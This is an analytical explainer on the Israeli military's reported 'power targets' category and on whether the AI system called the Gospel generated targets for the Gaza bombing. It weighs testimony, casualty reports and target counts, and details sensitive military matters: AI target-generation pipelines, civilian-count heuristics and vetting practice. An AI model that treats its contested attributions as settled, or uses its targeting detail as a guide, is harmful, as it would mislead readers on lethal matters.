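# "Power targets" and AI-assisted target generation in Israel's bombing of Gaza

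## What are "power targets", and where did the category come from?

"Power targets" (*matarot otzem* in Hebrew) are a reported class of target in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The class covers high-rises and public buildings in Gaza whose destruction is supposed to have a wide effect on the population. "Power" here means might or strength, not electricity. Readers outside Israel mostly know the term from +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published with the Hebrew site Local Call on 30 November 2023, in the eighth week of the war in Gaza. The war began after Hamas, the Islamist movement that has governed Gaza since 2007, led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October in which militants killed more than 840 civilians and 350 soldiers and security personnel and took around 240 people captive.

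Later accounts tend to combine three claims: that the category exists, that the IDF bombed such buildings mainly to make civilians pressure Hamas, and that an AI system called the Gospel generated these particular targets. The evidence for each is different, and a reader can accept one without the others.

### The sources

Abraham spoke to seven anonymous current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They came from the Military Intelligence Directorate and the Air Force, the magazine later said in a podcast, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. For the purpose of power targets, the article relies mainly on three of them, who had planned or carried out such strikes in earlier operations. They said that a deliberate attack on Palestinian society was meant to put "civil pressure" on Hamas. This is first-hand testimony about the purpose of the earlier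 strikes, from which the article infers the purpose of those in October 2023.

Some of it is also the sources' inference. Abraham writes that they understood, "some explicitly and some implicitly", that the real purpose was damage to civilians. Presumably some had heard this from superiors and others had worked it out from the job.

According to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham has described two kinds of source: whistleblowers who want other Israelis to know what is going on, and people who talk openly because they think everything Israel has done in this war is justified. If any of the three sources belonged to the second kind, a grudge against the army is a less likely explanation for their account. In a reply that could apply to any class of target, the IDF Spokesperson told +972 Magazine that the army attacks military targets and does not attack civilians, and that Hamas places its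 operatives and assets in the heart of the civilian population.

### Four classes, with a blurred edge

From what the sources said, +972 Magazine sorts the targets in Gaza roughly into four classes:

- Tactical targets: armed cells, weapons stores, rocket launchers, headquarters, observation posts and other standard military objects.
- Underground targets: mainly tunnels. Many run beneath homes, so a strike can bring down the houses above.
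- Power targets: tall buildings in city centres, blocks of flats among them, and public buildings, for example a bank, a university or a ministry.
- Operatives' homes, or "family homes": private residences that the IDF destroys in order to kill one resident whom it suspects of belonging to Hamas or to Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

Abraham does not follow this scheme strictly. At the start of the article, he uses "power targets" for private residences as well as public buildings, infrastructure and high-rise blocks, but he later puts private homes in a separate class.

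This may be no more than loose syntax. But the last two classes would overlap even if the wording were precise, because a residential tower is full of homes, and a member of Hamas may live in one of them. The classes differ more in the reason for the strike than in the kind of building, so the same block could be put in either. The IDF bombs an operative's home to kill somebody who lives there, whereas the sources say it brings down a tower for the effect on everybody else.

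The IDF itself seems to have used the term even more broadly in October 2023. In 2021 the army struck nine power targets in eleven days, all of them high-rises. In the first five days of the 2023 war it counted more than a thousand, several hundred of them in two neighbourhoods. It seems unlikely that those were all towers and ministries, so either the category had expanded to include ordinary houses or the IDF was counting something smaller than a building.

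### How a power target was made before 2023

A source who took part in earlier offensives told +972 Magazine that the instruction was to look for high-rises with "half a floor" that the army could attribute to Hamas. That half floor might hold the office of a group's spokesperson or a place where operatives met. The source came to see the floor as an excuse for causing a lot of destruction.

A former intelligence official said that every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target will be able to. But another source, who had carried out these strikes, said that the army would never hit a tower without something inside that it could define as a military target.

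Next came the target file, which usually contained the target's alleged association with Hamas or another armed group. Target files also include a collateral damage estimate, the number of civilians the army expects a strike to kill. For power targets, planners put that number at zero because they assumed everybody would have left. A source with deep knowledge of the tactic said the people who compiled these targets were therefore not at all concerned about civilian deaths.

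This assumption matters a great deal because an estimate that counts only deaths leaves out the loss of dozens of flats and offices. An evacuated tower could therefore be approved easily, even when an occupied house might be refused. According to a security official who worked on earlier operations, a strike on a family home in the same period would not always be approved if the estimate was five deaths.

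On the day of the strike, the evacuation took two to three hours. The army phoned the residents, fired warning missiles and checked drone footage to confirm that people were leaving. Then the air force brought down the whole building. One source described using six planes and several tons of bombs on a single empty high-rise, and thought the target's military value clearly did not justify this.

Human Rights Watch's research supports much of the procedure that the magazine described. Between May and August 2021, two years before Abraham's article, it interviewed 18 Palestinians by phone about four Gaza City towers that Israel had bombed that May. At about 6 p.m. on 11 May, the Israeli military called the security guard of the 13-storey Hanadi tower and said that occupants should leave. It then fired small munitions as warning shots, which the IDF calls "a knock on the roof". At around 7:30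 p.m., a large munition hit the base of the tower, another struck the opposite side seconds later, and the building collapsed.

At al-Jawhara tower, the call went to people living next door. The small munitions hit at about 10 p.m. and the heavy ones at around 2 a.m. The interval was therefore an hour and a half in one case and at least four hours in the other, so "two to three hours" is best read as a rule of thumb. Nobody reported deaths or injuries at any of the four towers.

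These interviews also include an example similar to the half floor. A journalist who knew Hanadi told Human Rights Watch that Hamas parliament members and spokespersons had meeting offices there. The IDF said the tower housed Hamas military intelligence offices and a research and development headquarters, but published no evidence for this. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that fighters or their commanders were using any of the four buildings when they were bombed, or had been based there for long. However, its researchers could not enter Gaza, and tenants and shopkeepers may not know what their neighbours are doing.

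### From the Dahiya doctrine to al-Jalaa Tower

+972 Magazine traces the idea of power targets to the Dahiya doctrine, named after a suburb of Beirut that Israel bombed heavily in its 2006 war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Gadi Eizenkot, later the IDF's chief of staff, developed the doctrine. In the magazine's summary, it holds that Israel should respond to guerrilla groups with disproportionate force and strike civilian and government infrastructure, both to deter the groups and to make the population press them to stop.

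Theorists of coercion would call power targets, as the sources describe them, a form of punishment, although the residents are moved out before the strike. Davies (2020), in *How the Weak Deter the Strong*, a Royal Air Force officer's study of Gaza, distinguishes punishment, which works by inflicting severe harm, often on civilians, from denial, which convinces an enemy that its military strategy cannot succeed.

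The IDF had a military reason to look for such targets. Heller (2024), in *The Role of Airpower in Battle*, recounts that the Israeli government rejected an IDF plan to attack Lebanese infrastructure at the start of the 2006 war. The army then had few ways to put pressure on Hezbollah, because Hezbollah's small units, scattered among civilians, offered no "gravity centers" to strike. A prominent tower in the middle of Gaza City could give the army a way to apply such pressure.

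But the idea that power targets derive from the Dahiya doctrine is conjecture. The magazine writes only that they seem to have come from the same logic. The IDF strategy papers of 2015 and 2018, as Heller describes them, also emphasize wearing down the enemy's ability to fight, which is much closer to denial.

The pattern first appeared in Gaza at the end of the 2014 war. According to Amnesty International, the Israeli army totally destroyed four landmark buildings in the last four days of fighting: three residential tower blocks in Gaza City and a modern commercial centre in Rafah. Saud Abu Ramadan, who ran a media office on the eighth floor of Al Basha Tower, told a reporter that a random shell had hit the office in July, but this time the IDF called the occupants and told them to leave.

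The interview comes from +972 Magazine's *Why did Netanyahu take aim at Gaza's tallest towers?*, an angry article from that August that does not use the term "power targets". The article argues that an army that warns everyone to leave a building cannot be targeting militants hiding there, and concludes that the strikes were a show for Israeli voters. This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because an army may also want to destroy equipment or an office that remains after people leave.

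In 2023, +972 Magazine described these attacks as the first time the army publicly defined power targets. It reported that the security establishment had explained at the time that the strikes were meant to show Gazans that "nothing is immune anymore" and to push Hamas towards a ceasefire. This is close to an official statement of purpose, although the magazine names no official. It doesn't explain how the strikes would put pressure on Hamas, which might have responded to residents' anger or simply wanted to prevent more of the city from being destroyed.

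The next case came in November 2018, when an incursion by Israeli special forces into Gaza set off two days of heavy exchanges of fire. JNS's *IDF destroys major Hamas assets, as rocket barrage challenges air defenses* reported that the air force hit 160 targets and levelled a Hamas television station and the headquarters of Hamas's intelligence and internal security. In that English report, the IDF used the phrase "four unique strategic assets". +972 Magazine says the air force attacked power targets in the same round of fighting, including high-rises, shopping centres and the television station, and quotes an air force officer of the time who used the term. The officer said that such strikes have a very significant effect on the other side, and that the air force had killed nobody because it made sure people had left the building and its surroundings.

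In May 2021, Israel bombed nine high-rises in Gaza. The best known is al-Jalaa Tower, which housed Al Jazeera, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse. The IDF called it a Hamas military target and said the entire tower had to come down because armed groups had occupied several floors, but sources told +972 Magazine that it was a power target.

These two statements can both be true, though people usually read them as a contradiction. If every power target file contained some link to an armed group, the army could truthfully call each building a military target and still have picked it for its height and address. The dispute is over how much of al-Jalaa the armed groups used and why the army destroyed the whole building.

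One security source said the 2021 strikes were meant to put pressure on Hamas and to give the Israeli public "a victory image". The 2014 article had raised the same suspicion. The source also said that the strikes did not work, and that the army could have used more accurate weapons to hit whatever it found in a tower.

### How well is the term attested?

Many who now write of "power targets" took the phrase from Abraham. The scholar Lucy Suchman, for instance, refers to "so called" power targets when summarising the investigation. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian, said in April 2026 that the military's name for civilian real-estate targets is *otzem*. But Raz also draws on +972, so this is independent evidence only if Raz learned the word separately, through soldiers or documents.

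The better evidence is two statements in the investigation that do not come from its anonymous sources: the air force officer's 2018 remark, and the count of power targets that the IDF Spokesperson gave in October 2023, seven weeks before Abraham's article came out. If +972 Magazine quotes and translates them faithfully, which a reader without Hebrew can't check, the category was never a secret and the IDF had used the name in public. Neither statement, as quoted, defines the category or gives a purpose for the strikes beyond having an effect on "the other side".

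Hebrew military writing from before 2023 contains some of the thinking behind power targets without using the term. In an IDF journal issue on air power, published between the 2014 and 2021 wars, *ניצחון מהאוויר* ("Victory from the Air"), by an air force major identified only as א', argued that wars against groups like Hamas depend more on the enemy's intentions than on its capabilities. The major wrote that Israel could hit all the "painful" families of targets hard from the air while keeping harm to uninvolved people low. In the same issue, a lieutenant colonel identified as י' worried in *עוצמה אווירית רלבנטית מול חמאס וחיזבאללה* ("Relevant Air Power against Hamas and Hezbollah") that the world also sees the infrastructure Israel strikes as civilian, and that the damage to Israel's standing accumulates.

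Neither officer writes of *matarot otzem* as a class of target. But two articles are a tiny sample, and a working label used in targeting rooms might never appear in a journal of ideas. The major's argument also differs from the reasoning that Abraham's sources describe. The major wanted the pain to fall on Hamas, and א' cites the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that bombing meant to make civilians' lives hard turns their anger on the attacker.

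## How does the Gospel produce targets, and did it produce the power targets?

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) is an IDF AI system that proposes buildings and other fixed sites as targets. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch, developed the system, and one of its earliest public mentions was an innovation award it won in 2020, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, Brumfiel's (2023) report for the American broadcaster NPR. A separate system, Lavender, rates people.

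The Gospel's main user is the Targets Administrative Division (called the Target Directorate or the Targets Center in some accounts), which Military Intelligence set up in 2019. In earlier wars the air force had run out of targets after a few weeks. The division was supposed to prevent this by filling a "target bank" of approved targets before the next war, as Noah Sylvia explains in *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

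### One building's route to a strike

The fullest descriptions come from the Israeli historian Adam Raz, who interviewed officers in 2023 and 2024 and published the results in April 2026, and from The Washington Post, which spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems for a December 2024 investigation. To illustrate the steps they describe, suppose that a Hamas spokesperson rents an office on the third floor of an eight-storey block in Gaza City.

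The army already holds intercepted calls, satellite and drone images, phone numbers, social media profiles and much else in a shared database known as "the pool". Hundreds of algorithms search this material. One might detect that a known operative's phone is often in the block, and another might find the address in a chat group. The Gospel combines their estimates, and analysts can query it. According to Raz, the Gospel produces a set of coordinates and a probability score.

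The examples that former officers gave the Post involve finding hidden things. Developers trained one algorithm to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets, and a former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. A tower can be found without AI, so for the invented block, AI would be useful for linking the third floor to Hamas. None of the former officers' examples involves such a link.

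People then have to turn the proposal into a target, a step Israelis call *haflala*, "incrimination". According to the Post's sources, the rules required analysts to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank.

The block is now a target, but nobody has ordered a strike. Officers choose the timing and the weapon and estimate the collateral damage separately, using other software. Early in the war, the division's technologists wrote an app called "Benji" that assigns a bomb, missile or shell to each target, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, an admiring report from early November 2023.

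One soldier described to The Washington Post an order to estimate the number of civilians in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza using another program. It compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast with the number of people thought to live in the district. If the number of phones was 25% or less of the number of people, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander. The soldier objected that this ignored phones that were switched off and children who didn't have one.

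A report that the army "used AI" in bombing a tower could therefore mean that it used AI to propose the tower as a target, to choose the bomb or to estimate who was inside. Only the first use would mean that the Gospel had generated the target.

### What the system learns from

In a September 2024 technical and legal analysis, Human Rights Watch said the Gospel likely uses "positive unlabeled learning", which trains an algorithm on data where some examples are labeled "yes" and the rest are unlabeled.

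In a hypothetical set of 1,000 buildings, analysts have confirmed that armed groups use 20 and have said nothing about the other 980. A pattern in the phone data appears in 100 buildings, including 16 of the confirmed 20. Because the pattern is common among known sites and rare elsewhere, the algorithm ranks the other 84 buildings with the pattern as suspicious.

To turn that rank into a probability, someone has to assume what share of the real sites the analysts have already found. If they have found half, and the ones they found are typical, then 32 of the 100 buildings are real sites. Sixteen of those are already known, which leaves 16 real sites among the other 84 buildings, or 19%. If they have found only a quarter, the same calculation gives 48 of the 84, or 57%, which is three times as high for the same buildings.

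Rejected sites would help to correct this. If analysts had reviewed the files on 30 of those 84 buildings and rejected 27, the developers could see that the pattern is right about one time in ten. But the IDF hadn't kept such rejections, Brumfiel reports, citing a study of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel. The institute found that the system had plenty of data on targets but none on sites analysts had rejected, which biased its training. Blaise Misztal, the institute's vice president, said in 2023 that he hoped the army had fixed the problem.

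The missing rejections make Human Rights Watch's guess more plausible, because positive unlabeled learning is designed for such data. It is still a guess, because Human Rights Watch extends the method to the Gospel by analogy. The organisation's best technical evidence is a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI about a tool for finding people, which it believes is Lavender or something built on the same technology.

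### How closely do people check?

In a short statement on 2 November 2023, quoted by +972 Magazine, the IDF said the Gospel uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace" by improving intelligence material. A senior intelligence official added that the targets allowed precise strikes with great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants. According to Brumfiel's summary of the statement, the system makes a recommendation and a human analyst decides whether to pass it on.

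The IDF published a longer statement in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. In it, the IDF (2024) describes the Gospel more modestly, as a tool that suggests physical objects for an analyst to look into. According to the IDF, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF calls reports that the system selects targets autonomously "completely false" and says that such tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own".

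The two statements differ more in emphasis than in substance. A tool can speed up target production without doing all of it, and the words "on their own" allow for that. A former intelligence officer also told +972 Magazine that a person checks the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them", and that the emphasis is on quantity. Someone who had worked in the Targets Administrative Division described preparing targets automatically from a checklist, with "no time to delve deep into the target", and being judged by the number produced.

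The disagreement, then, is about how much the check is worth. The Washington Post's interviewees gave vetting times ranging from three minutes to five hours per recommendation. Critics are not the only source for the lower figure. A 2023 press report, as summarised by the news digest Daily Alert, presented the ability to confirm a new target in three minutes instead of 24 hours as an achievement.

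Staff numbers do not show that reviews had to be so short. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked in the target factory around the clock in the early days of the war. If each worked eight hours a day, and the division produced the 150 targets a day that Ynetnews reported, there would have been 16 staff hours per target. But some of those soldiers had other jobs, and the staff also spent time on proposals that failed and on names from Lavender.

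Pressure on analysts may matter more than hours. Tal Mimran, who worked for the Israeli government on targeting in earlier operations, told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure are more likely to accept the machine's suggestion whether or not it is right. The IDF's procedure does little to counter this because the analyst begins with that suggestion. Having an officer assess the same building without knowing its score would test the suggestion better.

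In the RUSI commentary, Sylvia doubts that the system is as capable as either side implies. To produce a finished target, it would have to take in data in many formats, judge how reliable each item was, match it with existing records and, by some accounts, estimate civilian deaths. Sylvia writes that such a system would be far beyond any other that armies use in the field, and that commanders would not trust it. More probably, software finds patterns and points to areas of interest, with "humans creating the actual target".

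The Post's description lies somewhere between the two. Its sources describe the Gospel as a collection of narrow predictors rather than a single machine that does everything, but they also say that it gave the coordinates of tunnels and rockets. They contradict a report, mentioned by Sylvia, that the system gave no output explaining why it chose a target. The Post says that an analyst could double-click to see the information behind a prediction.

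### How many targets did it produce?

The best-known figures come from Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff until January 2023. Others come from army briefings and talks that JNS, The Jerusalem Post and other outlets reported.

| Period | Reported output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Gospel | 50 Gaza targets a year, at times | Kochavi, in +972 Magazine |
| Before the Gospel | 50–100 in 300 days from a group of 20 officers | Mimran, in Brumfiel |
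| Before 2019 | 10 found and approved in 10 days | The Jerusalem Post |
| After 2019 | About 100 found and approved in 10 days | The Jerusalem Post |
| 2022 | A former year's output in a month | Kochavi, in JNS |
| May 2021 war | 100 new targets a day | Kochavi, in +972 Magazine |
| May 2021 war | About 200 from the Gospel, out of 1,500 struck | Brumfiel |
| May 2021 war | 450 struck with the help of data science | The Washington Post |
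| October to early November 2023 | About 150 a day; over 12,000 in all | Ynetnews |

These numbers differ widely, even between Kochavi's own two comparisons. Doing a year's work in a month is a twelvefold gain, while going from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is a 730-fold gain. The second comparison is between a wartime peak and a poor year in peacetime. The Jerusalem Post's figures give a tenfold gain, and they are probably the best guide to how fast the target bank grew because they count approved targets over ordinary weeks.

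For 2021, a rate of 100 a day over 11 days would give 1,100 targets. Kochavi said that the army attacked about half of the targets the machine generated, which would mean about 550 strikes, close to the 450 that a Unit 8200 commander claimed in a talk at Tel Aviv University. The figure of about 200 may count only the Gospel and not the other programs, or the army may have switched the system on partway through the war. Either way, at least a thousand of the 1,500 targets struck in 2021 seem to have come from other sources.

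The 12,000 figure is harder to interpret because outlets reported the same announcement differently. A Guardian article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the division *identified* more than 12,000 targets. Defense Mirror's *Over 12,000 Targets in Gaza Attacked* reports that the IDF had *attacked* that many. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza*, credits AI with nearly the whole total.

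The figure was probably a count of strikes. The IDF Spokesperson said that the army had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. At that rate, it would have attacked roughly 11,600 by 2 November. If the figure does count strikes, it includes everything that aircraft, ships and artillery hit, regardless of how the targets were found, and the Gospel's share is unknown.

### Did the Gospel generate the power targets?

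+972 Magazine does not say that the Gospel produced the power targets. It reports that the system generates, "among other things", recommendations to attack the homes of suspected operatives, and it discusses power targets in a different part of the article. It mentions the Gospel to explain why the army had not run out of targets after nearly two months, so the explanation concerns the later weeks of the bombing. "Among other things" could include towers, but no source in the article describes the system proposing one.

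Citing media reports, Human Rights Watch goes further and lists power targets among the Gospel's outputs. Its list closely matches the magazine's four classes of target, but the magazine was describing what Israeli aircraft struck, not what the Gospel recommended. Human Rights Watch seems to have treated those classes as the Gospel's outputs, so its list adds little independent evidence that the system produced power targets.

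There is an indirect reason to suspect a connection between the Gospel and the power targets. Mimran says the Gospel imitates what a group of intelligence officers used to do. If those officers' old files on high-rises were in the training data, the system may also have learned to look for a Hamas "half floor". Nobody has said publicly whether the training data included those files.

Raz makes the strongest claim, that the early bombing would have been impossible without the Gospel. The argument rests partly on a reported exchange at the start of the war, in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu demanded 5,000 targets and Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, replied that the army did not have that many approved. If the army had too few targets, the argument goes, something must have produced more very quickly.

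But the army struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, not 5,000, and called about half of them power targets. Halevi's reported answer rules out a bank of 5,000 targets, but not one of 3,000 or 4,000. According to Ynetnews, the division entered the war with "several thousand" identified targets in Gaza and had since tripled its list. If the tripled list is the 12,000, the division began with about 4,000 targets, over a thousand more than the army struck in the first five days. However, some of these "identified" targets may still have been waiting for approval.

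The Washington Post supports this order of events. It reports that the first bombing drew on a database compiled over years, and that the army turned to the Gospel to refill its target bank when it ran low. The Post doesn't say when the army did this, and it describes the database as including home addresses, tunnels and other infrastructure but doesn't mention high-rises.

Production during the war also looks too slow to explain all the power targets. If the division's average of 150 new targets a day held in the first week, it would have added 750 in five days. Even if all of those were power targets, nearly 600 of the 1,329 would have had to come from elsewhere. But tripling a list of 4,000 in under four weeks would have taken about 300 new targets a day, and at that rate all 1,329 power targets could have been new.

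A large target bank doesn't prove that the army needed AI, either. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 the air force ran out of worthwhile targets after three weeks of striking 100 to 200 a day, or 2,100 to 4,200 in total. This was five years before the division existed. Soldiers found some of those targets during the fighting, but the rest were too many to have come from a stock that grew by only 50 a year. Towers and ministries are also the easiest targets to list by hand.

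However, a target that was in the bank before the war could have come from the Gospel. The IDF says it first used the system in an operation in 2021, more than two years before the Hamas attack. At ten approved targets a day, the rate reported in The Jerusalem Post, the division could have added 3,650 in a year, although some would have been in Lebanon. Raz could therefore be right that the Gospel contributed a great deal to the early bombing, even if it proposed almost nothing in the first week of the war.

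Raz's case also depends on the pace of the bombing. Raz told the Post that the army was hitting about two targets a minute at the height of the campaign. That rate would mean 2,880 targets in a full day, more than the IDF counted in the first five days combined, so it can only describe short bursts. Aircraft can strike at that pace from a list that is years old, so the pace doesn't show that the targets were new.

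On this evidence, most of the power targets struck in the first five days were probably already on file, but it is unclear how many of those files began with a suggestion from the Gospel. The officers involved may not know either. Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one doubted that even the people who wrote the reports could tell.

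## What was bombed, and was the aim to put pressure on civilians?

On 11 October 2023, the fifth day of the war, the IDF Spokesperson told Israeli reporters what the air force had bombed so far. According to +972 Magazine, the army had struck 2,687 targets and classed 1,329 of them as power targets. These included 182 in Shuja'iyya and 312 in al-Furqan, two neighbourhoods of Gaza City.

The IDF (2023) repeated the total in its English recap of 12 October but gave no figure for power targets. The breakdown does appear in the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *IAF hits Gaza on 'unprecedented scale'; Strip's power plant shuts down* (2023), which cites military data and describes the 1,329 as "multi-story buildings containing Hamas assets", including war rooms. Perhaps the reporter used this phrase to explain a Hebrew label that English readers wouldn't know.

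### Why they cannot all have been towers

The 1,329 power targets bombed in five days are unlikely to have all been towers, although the phrase "multi-story buildings" suggests that. That is about 266 power targets a day, compared with nine in the whole of the 2021 war.

The IDF would barely have had enough bombs to destroy 1,329 towers. It said it dropped 6,000 bombs in those five days, weighing about 4,000 tons in all, which is roughly 1.5 tons per target. One of Abraham's sources said a single high-rise took several tons. At three tons each, 1,329 towers would have taken almost all of the 4,000 tons, leaving very little for the other 1,358 targets. This is only a rough check, since the air force later brought down Gaza City's tallest building with two missiles.

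Other counts from the same week are also hard to reconcile with so many targets being towers. Al-Monitor's *Israel vows Hamas's destruction after deadly assault* (2023) reported that Israel had levelled over 1,000 buildings of all kinds by 11 October. In a press release two days later, the IDF (2023) said it had struck 750 targets overnight, including 12 military assets "each located in a multi-story building". That is under 2% of the night's targets, compared with half in the first five days. Either the air force had almost stopped bombing tall buildings, or the press release used a much stricter definition than the earlier count.

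The figures for the two neighbourhoods suggest what the looser definition may have been. In a Telegram post quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Israeli Defence Forces report 450 Hamas targets hit in Gaza Strip* (2023), the IDF said it had struck over 450 targets in al-Furqan in 24 hours. If these included the 312 power targets, about two thirds of the targets the air force hit there were labelled power targets. The IDF (2023) had reported 150 strikes in Shuja'iyya within a few hours on 8 October and called the neighbourhood a "terror nest".

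The army seems to have applied the term to much of what it hit in districts it regarded as Hamas strongholds. Many of these targets were presumably ordinary low-rise blocks of flats. The army may also have counted several targets in one building, since the Spokesperson referred to "assets used by terrorist organizations inside residential buildings". In either case, the figure of 1,329 shows how widely the IDF used the category, but it isn't a count of demolished high-rises.

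Israel bombed public buildings that week. +972 Magazine mentions the ministries of culture and national economy, the bar association and a telecommunications company's building. The IDF gave reasons for some such strikes. It said it had hit two bank branches in Beit Hanoun, in the north, that Hamas used. The IDF's *Daily Recap* (2023) called the Islamic University in Gaza City "an important operational and military center" and said that Hamas trained intelligence operatives and developed weapons there. It also mentioned fundraising at university conferences and close ties with Hamas leaders, neither of which is a military use of the building.

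### Buildings that fell with people inside

Planners had treated power targets as buildings that would be empty when bombed. Brigadier General Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said in October 2023 that the army no longer used roof knocking "where there is an enemy". He called it a term for "rounds" of fighting, not for war.

+972 Magazine names three buildings that it assumes were power targets and that Israel bombed with people inside:

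- The Babel Building in Gaza City, on 10 October. A man who pulled bodies from the ruins said the strike killed ten people, three of them journalists.
- Al-Taj, a 12-storey residential block in Gaza City, on 25 October. Residents said that there was no warning and that the collapse buried about 120 people. One of them, Yousef Amar Sharaf, wrote that 37 members of the family had died.
- Al-Mohandseen, an eight-storey residential block in the Nuseirat refugee camp, on 31 October. It stood in the southern zone to which Israel had told people to flee, and displaced families were sheltering there. Rescuers reportedly recovered between 30 and 45 bodies on the first day, and journalists estimated that more than 150 people had died.

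These early tolls are rough. Human Rights Watch reported in April 2024 that the strike on al-Mohandseen, which it calls the Engineers' Building, had killed at least 106 civilians. It said it had found no evidence of a military target there.

No public document shows how the army classed any of the three buildings. The magazine based its assumption on their height, but a tall residential block could just as well have been in another class. On 10 October, Israel bombed an apartment building in the Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood and killed 40 people. Amnesty investigators found that a Hamas member lived on one of the upper floors but was out at the time. This sounds more like a strike on an operative's home. A tunnel under a building is another possible reason to bring it down.

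The lack of warning is some evidence against the assumption. Sources who had worked on power targets said the idea was to shock Gaza without necessarily killing large numbers of people, and a collapse that buries a hundred residents is a different sort of operation. But if the army did use old files on high-rises after giving up the evacuation procedure, the estimate of zero civilian deaths in those files would have been badly wrong unless somebody revised it.

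When +972 Magazine asked about particular strikes, the IDF Spokesperson answered in general terms, saying that the army had warned people in various ways and, "when the circumstances allowed it", had phoned those in or near a target. The spokesperson reported more than 25,000 live conversations, as well as millions of recorded calls, text messages and leaflets. This large effort probably saved lives, but the answer doesn't establish whether the army phoned anyone at al-Taj. *Statement by the IAF Chief of Staff, Brigadier General Omer Tischler* (2023), issued that December, lists evacuation among the air force's planning principles and calls the campaign "precise, focused, and process-based".

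### What was the bombing of October 2023 for?

Some of the evidence that strikes on power targets were meant to put pressure on civilians comes from people who had planned or carried out such strikes before the war. One of them described the Hamas office in a tower as an excuse for destruction and added, "That is what they told us," so this source claims to have heard it from others in the army. Another said the strikes were supposed to make Gazans feel that Hamas was not in control.

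The source who had heard of this purpose from others also explained why no official would admit to it. If the army said openly that it was bringing down a high-rise to put pressure on the families who lived there, the source told +972 Magazine, "this would itself be seen as terrorism". This is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because officials would then be silent about this purpose whether or not it was real.

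Tishler responded that the air force does not attack civilians and that "behind every attack there is a target". The general said the strikes were precise and professional "but not surgically" so, because the air force was using thousands of munitions, the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle reported. Abraham's sources made a similar claim about targets in the earlier tower strikes, but denied that the targets were the reason for destroying the towers. Tishler did not address this in these remarks.

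Some officials spoke as if destruction were a goal in itself. Daniel Hagari, the IDF Spokesperson, said on 9 October that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Netanyahu promised to turn the places where Hamas operated into a city of ruins. But the government may have wanted destruction in order to punish Gaza, deter Hezbollah or clear the way for ground troops. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that senior officers knew they had failed on 7 October and were looking for an image of victory that would save their reputation.

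The idea of civilian pressure is also hard to apply to this war. Pressure needs a demand that the other side can meet to make the bombing stop. In 2014 the demand was a ceasefire. In October 2023 Israel's declared aim was to eradicate Hamas, which frightened residents could not persuade Hamas to accept. They might have pushed for the release of the captives or turned on Hamas, but none of the sources the magazine quotes says that planners had either in mind that October.

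The sources' experience came from earlier operations, so their testimony is better evidence of why the army compiled such files than of why it used so many of them at once. If most of the power targets were already on file when the war began, a commander under orders to strike hard may have worked through the list without considering pressure on civilians. In that case, the army would have bombed an office block because it was available, though planners had chosen it years earlier for its effect on Gaza City.

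The claim that the bombing was meant to put pressure on civilians is fairly well supported for the strikes before 2023, and plausible but unproven for those of October 2023. An order or briefing from the week of the October strikes, or testimony from someone who selected the targets, could change this assessment.

### The tower campaign of 2025

The clearest official statements about pressure come from almost two years later. On 3 September 2025, as Israeli forces prepared to take Gaza City, Defence Minister Israel Katz said that Hamas could either accept Israel's conditions for ending the war, mainly releasing all hostages and disarming, or see Gaza become like Rafah and Beit Hanoun, which Israel had already largely destroyed. The strikes on towers began two days later, according to Long War Journal's *IDF targets high-rise buildings as Gaza City offensive ramps up*.

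On the morning of 5 September, the army announced that it would bomb high-rises that Hamas had turned into "terrorist infrastructure". Less than an hour later it said it had hit one, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Three missiles brought down the building, Mushtaha Tower, two hours after the army warned people in the area, according to Axios' *Israel bombs high-rise buildings in Gaza City ahead of massive offensive* (2025). Shortly before the tower collapsed, Katz said that "the bolt is now being lifted from the gates of hell".

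Amnesty International's *Israel's systematic destruction of high-rise buildings must be investigated as war crimes* (May 2026) is the fullest account of what followed. It covers 13 residential and commercial buildings that Israel destroyed or severely damaged in Gaza City in September and October 2025. Amnesty interviewed 16 people, including former residents and witnesses, verified more than 25 videos and examined satellite images.

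Most buildings got a warning this time, usually a phone call to one resident, who had to alert everyone else. At Mushtaha Tower 6, where 76 families lived, a professor carried a two-year-old down from the eighth floor and needed neighbours' help to move an 85-year-old father. They waited outside for perhaps two hours. The professor said they could have taken some belongings if they had known they had that long. A woman at the 15-storey al-Soussi Tower said residents had 20 minutes to leave, and a man at al-Najm, a ten-storey block in the al-Shati refugee camp, said they had five.

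The IDF gave military reasons for the strikes. It said Hamas had built infrastructure under Mushtaha Tower for ambushes and escape. The IDF's *Three Waves of Strikes Completed and Over 360 Terror Targets Struck* (2025) listed cameras, observation centres, and sniper and anti-tank positions in high-rises. After later strikes, the IDF mostly issued the same paragraph about intelligence equipment and observation posts, often without naming the building. Amnesty International found no evidence that fighters were using any of the 13 buildings, and the IDF did not reply when asked what each target had been.

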